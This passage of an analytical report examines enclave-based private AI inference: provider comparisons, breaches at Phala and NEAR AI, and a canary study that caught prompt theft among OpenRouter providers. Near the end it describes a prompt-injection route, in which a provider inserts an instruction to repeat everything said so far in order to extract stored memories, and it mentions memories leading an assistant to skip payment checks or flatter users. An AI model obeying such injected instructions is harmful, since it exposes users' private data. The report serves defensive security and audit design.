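| Service | What outsiders can inspect | Outside review | Where lasting user data stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Software images and part of the source | Open research programme with rewards | The user's device |
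| Google Private AI Compute | Neither source nor binaries | NCC Group | Outside the service, which discards each session's data |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Published software hashes and audit findings | Trail of Bits and others | The user's phone |
| Cohere Model Vault | Attestation reports; source code planned | Planned, once the code is public | Not specified; the primer covers requests and responses |
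| NEAR AI | Code, dependencies and configuration | Volunteers, plus the audit of shared software | The company's systems, some of them outside enclaves |
| Phala | Code and attestation reports | Volunteers, plus the audit of shared software | Customers' own confidential machines |

### Deleting a request is easier than keeping a memory

Apple, Google and Meta designed their services to discard a request's data once the work is done. This is good for privacy, but it makes these services weak evidence that an enclave can protect an assistant's memory for months.

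One reason is that deleting data limits what an intruder can take. If a person sends ten requests a day, an intruder who spends one day inside a service that deletes everything sees ten of that person's requests, along with any memories the phone sent with them. If the service keeps six months of history and the intruder can unlock it, the same break-in exposes about 1,800 requests.

Keys are also harder to manage when a server stores memories, because it must recover the old key after every restart and software update, whereas a server that keeps nothing can create a new key each time it starts. Someone has to decide which new software versions may have the old key, and one bad decision exposes the whole store. Users depend on the provider's judgement if the provider controls the key service. Keeping the key on users' devices, as the research system Opal does, prevents the provider from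 quietly approving a new version by itself, but users who lose their devices could also lose their stored memories.

Phala's cloud service lets customers run their own confidential machines, which receive stored secrets when they start. In 2026, Phala reported on its status page that a flaw in the service's API had let an attacker replace the script that runs before launch on other customers' machines. Saving the change restarted each machine, and the new script copied the secrets to the attacker's server. Phala says the attestation chain was unaffected and that the attack reached only machines whose keys came from its "offchain" key service, not those using the "onchain" service, which relies on a blockchain. The enclave hardware worked, but the attacker had reconfigured the machines it protected. A store of user memories would need a rule that withholds keys after any such change until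 the user, or someone acting for them, approves it.

In the November break-in at NEAR AI, the intruder could have watched at most a day's requests on the protected inference server, but took stored user data from the unprotected part of the service. NEAR AI reports that the intruder reached 18 agents running outside enclaves on an older system and retrieved their chat histories, settings and logs. The intruder also took the account details of about 100 users from an internal system.

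OpenAI and Anthropic matter more than the smaller providers because many people already keep long-term memories with their assistants. Neither has announced that it serves those memories from enclaves. According to Miller, who links to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. The trial does not yet show how a finished service would perform. If it covers only single requests, saved memories could remain in ordinary storage that OpenAI can read.

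Anthropic's main public contribution is the design paper it wrote with Pattern Labs in 2025. The paper includes data retrieved from storage among the inputs an enclave should protect, so its principles could cover user memory. It explains how to build an enclave system but does not describe a running one. It also covers only inference, so it does not address using private data to tune a model's weights.

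### Two million planted secrets

Many AI requests pass through companies that rent out computing power or forward traffic. OpenRouter, a large gateway, gives customers one interface to many such providers. Customers can ask for "zero data retention", meaning the provider should not store a request after processing it. A November 2026 study by the security company Dragos showed that this setting can guarantee little.

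*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent about two million prompts between July and November. The prompts contained canaries, planted secrets that raise an alarm when used. Each prompt had its own web link and credentials, such as keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. If anyone opened a link or tried a key, the researchers could trace it to the prompt it came from and the company that had received it.

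Researchers found that attackers had stolen data from three providers, none of which knew until the researchers told them. The earliest theft began in mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach, in which an attacker took every canary prompt sent during a few short windows in late October. About two hundred of those prompts contained Amazon keys, and the attacker tested some within hours. Some stolen requests had the zero-retention flag. The provider had rejected others before they reached a model, which suggests that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived.

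Sellers on a marketplace for AI computing also obtained customers' data without a break-in, by offering the lowest prices and logging what customers sent. One seller used a computer on a home connection in France to try passwords taken from two prompts. Another gateway had quietly forwarded some of its customers' traffic to this marketplace. The researchers traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems they could not identify, as well as a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. An auditor who tested a model through that seller would have got results for an altered prompt.

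The researchers also found that a Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the canary prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. The same thing happened when they sent prompts to American companies that hosted these models. In one case, someone posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after the researchers sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. The Hacker News infers that the person had a copy of the full prompt, but a log containing only links would explain the post equally well.

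The method has a blind spot. If an attacker copies a share s of the requests and tries each stolen key with probability u, then the chance that at least one of n planted keys raises an alarm is

P = 1 − (1 − su)ⁿ.

If an attacker copies all 200 keys and has a 1% chance (u) of trying each one, the probability P that the alarm sounds is about 87%. If the attacker only wants to read the text, u is zero and the alarm never sounds. A thief looking for passwords is therefore much easier to catch than a developer who trains on an auditor's questions or someone who reads users' medical histories.

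### Facts and guesses about the providers

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers after its own investigations. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each a specific model from a specific provider. Constantin (2026) notes in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that some of these changes were precautionary, so the figure is not a count of endpoints caught misusing data. OpenRouter says the research found no breach of its own systems and that it is adapting the canary method for continuous testing.

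Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter named the three companies. Miller says they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, citing an X post from an account under the name Jordan Nanos. A Jordan Nanos also co-wrote *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), an industry newsletter that mentions the Dragos findings. The poster may well have good contacts, but the post is still a second-hand account.

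The three removed providers may also not be the same as the three that attackers breached, because OpenRouter was responding to broken data policies as well as break-ins. The evidence for each identification varies:

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter removed three providers | Its own announcement | Established |
| Phala was one of them | The post on X, and OpenRouter traffic that fell to nothing after 11 November | Likely |
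| AtlasCloud and GMICloud were the others | The post on X | Unconfirmed |
| MiniMax is the unnamed Chinese lab | MiniMax's description of similar behaviour | Likely |
| Together was one of the three breached providers | Its notice about prompts leaked in June and July | Possible; the dates overlap with the earliest breach |

The providers' replies differ in how much they admit. anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises MiniMax's notice of 24 November. MiniMax said that a security system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them and automatically opened some. It said it had since disabled the system on the routes it had identified, deleted the stored links, and found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the opening of the links. Deleting the links protects users but makes MiniMax's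 account harder for outsiders to check.

Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed and to replace it. Novita, another provider, published its own notice about MiniMax requests. OpenRouter also links to an incident report by Phala and says some affected providers have made no public statement.

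### What enclaves did and did not prevent

If Phala was among the breached providers, a company that sells only enclave-based inference had the kind of failure that enclaves are meant to prevent. Miller notes that enclave providers are overrepresented among the three suspected companies, since together they carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. But three companies are too few to show that enclave providers are less secure than others.

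The breached Phala server was running in bypass mode, with its enclave unused, and the attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected area. An independent developer, Steve Phillips, had previously reported similar problems with production traffic passing through software in bypass mode. Phala had therefore been warned that its live systems might not match its security design.

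Users could have noticed such a server only if their software checked the attestation. Phala's *Private Inference* advertises a signed receipt with every response, which customers can verify against the gateway's attestation. The receipt is useful in a later dispute, but it arrives after the prompt has been sent. Cohere's procedure is better for preventing leaks, because the customer's software checks the enclave before sending anything.

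A gateway makes this check harder. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* explains that every company that handles an ordinary request can read the whole prompt and answer. Even if the last server is a perfect enclave, the companies in between can read the user's text unless the user's own software encrypts it so that only that enclave can decrypt it. OpenRouter's customers mostly relied on OpenRouter to choose providers that behaved well.

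| What went wrong | Would a properly used enclave have helped? |
|---|---|
| An attacker copied requests as they arrived | Yes, if users encrypted them to a verified enclave |
| A reseller logged its customers' prompts | Yes, if the reseller could forward only ciphertext |
| A security system opened links found in prompts | Yes, if the system ran outside the enclave; otherwise only if reviewers noticed it |
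| An intruder ran code inside NEAR AI's inference server | No, because the flaw was in the approved software |
| Venice's server could replace the key for encrypting answers | No, because the server handled that key outside the encryption |

An enclave has to reject instructions that others add to a user's prompt, even if the prompt is encrypted. Miller reproduces a claim by the security researcher KTibow that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat everything said so far and then read the reply. For an assistant with memory, that reply could include months of personal information.

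### Scale without proof of secrecy

These services show that enclaves can handle real demand. OpenRouter sent Phala about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month before traffic stopped. The hypothetical audit's 60 million tokens of answers equal one or two minutes of that traffic. Because of the server in bypass mode, enclaves did not protect all of the traffic, so its volume is better evidence of capacity than of confidential computing at that scale. Apple and Meta have shown that people can use such a service without understanding attestation, because their devices perform the checks.

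Heavy use is much weaker evidence of secrecy, because an undetected leak leaves no public record. Before the canary study, all three breached providers could have truthfully said that they knew of no theft, though one had been going on since July. The same problem applies to services with better reputations, and private services deliberately keep few logs, so there is less evidence to investigate when something goes wrong.

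Canaries could provide some of the missing evidence. With the provider's permission, researchers could send planted keys through an enclave service for several months. A future audit could also include an invented user whose memory contains a fake password, and a few expendable questions about invented facts. If a later model reproduced those facts, the auditor would have good reason to suspect that someone had copied the questions. The auditor would learn little if it didn't, since a model can be trained on a text once without memorizing it.

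### A way in for auditors

Hiding user memory from the developer also hides it from the developer's safety staff. If harmless coding notes led an assistant to skip checks before a payment, engineers who could read the affected accounts might eventually notice. In a service that keeps those notes private, neither the engineers nor an outside auditor would see the problem unless the user reported it or a program inside the enclave checked for it. Testing such a service requires a procedure that users have approved in advance, with fixed limits on what it may examine and release.

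None of the services discussed here appears to offer an outside auditor such a route, but they do offer or plan ways to inspect how data are handled. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest, as an optional requirement, that data owners be able to confirm which program is running and trace where their data go inside it. Cohere's plan to publish its code would serve the same purpose. An auditor could use either to find a hidden log, but not to learn whether a person's memories cause the model to flatter them.

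Google's system for studying chatbot use comes closer. It sorts opted-in transcripts inside an enclave and releases only noisy totals, which shows that a company can learn about private conversations through a narrow, preset channel. But Google chooses the questions, and the system analyses past conversations, whereas a memory audit would also have to run new prompts. The auditor-in-a-box proposal would let an outsider pose the questions, but it is still a prototype.

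Some privacy features make such a route harder to add. Apple and Meta designed their services so that an operator cannot steer a particular person's requests to a particular server, because an attacker could use that ability to target a victim. An audit of 300 volunteers needs similar steering, since their data must reach the audit program while everyone else's goes to the ordinary service. The volunteers' own devices could safely choose where to send the data. The company would publish the audit program in the same transparency log as its other software, and a device would send data to the program only after its owner had agreed.

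This would suit services that keep lasting memories on the phone. The device could send a copy of the memory to the audit enclave, and the auditor could separately send it encrypted questions. For memories that a provider encrypts with its own keys, the key service would need a rule that releases a copy only to the published audit program, for a limited time and with the user's consent.

Attackers would have reason to target the audit route. NEAR AI's intruder got in through an administrative function that should not have been reachable from outside, so an audit route should accept questions but no new code or weights, and should stay closed between audits. Companies would do best to build the route before they start storing memories in enclaves, because adding it later would change the approved software, and millions of users would then have to decide whether to trust a new program with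 memories they had already stored.
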